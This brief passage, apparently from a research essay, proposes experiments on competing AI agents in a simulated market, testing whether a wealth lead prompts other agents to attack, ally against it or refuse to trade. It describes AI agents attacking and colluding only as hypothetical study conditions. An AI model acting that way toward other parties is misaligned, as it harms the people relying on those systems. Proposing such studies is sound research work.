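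Nobody has measured m, attack time or defence time for competing AI agents. Researchers could start by giving one agent in a simulated market 10% more money than the others and letting all of them attack, form alliances or refuse to trade. Repeating the experiment with the leader's wealth hidden would show whether a visible lead attracts opposition.
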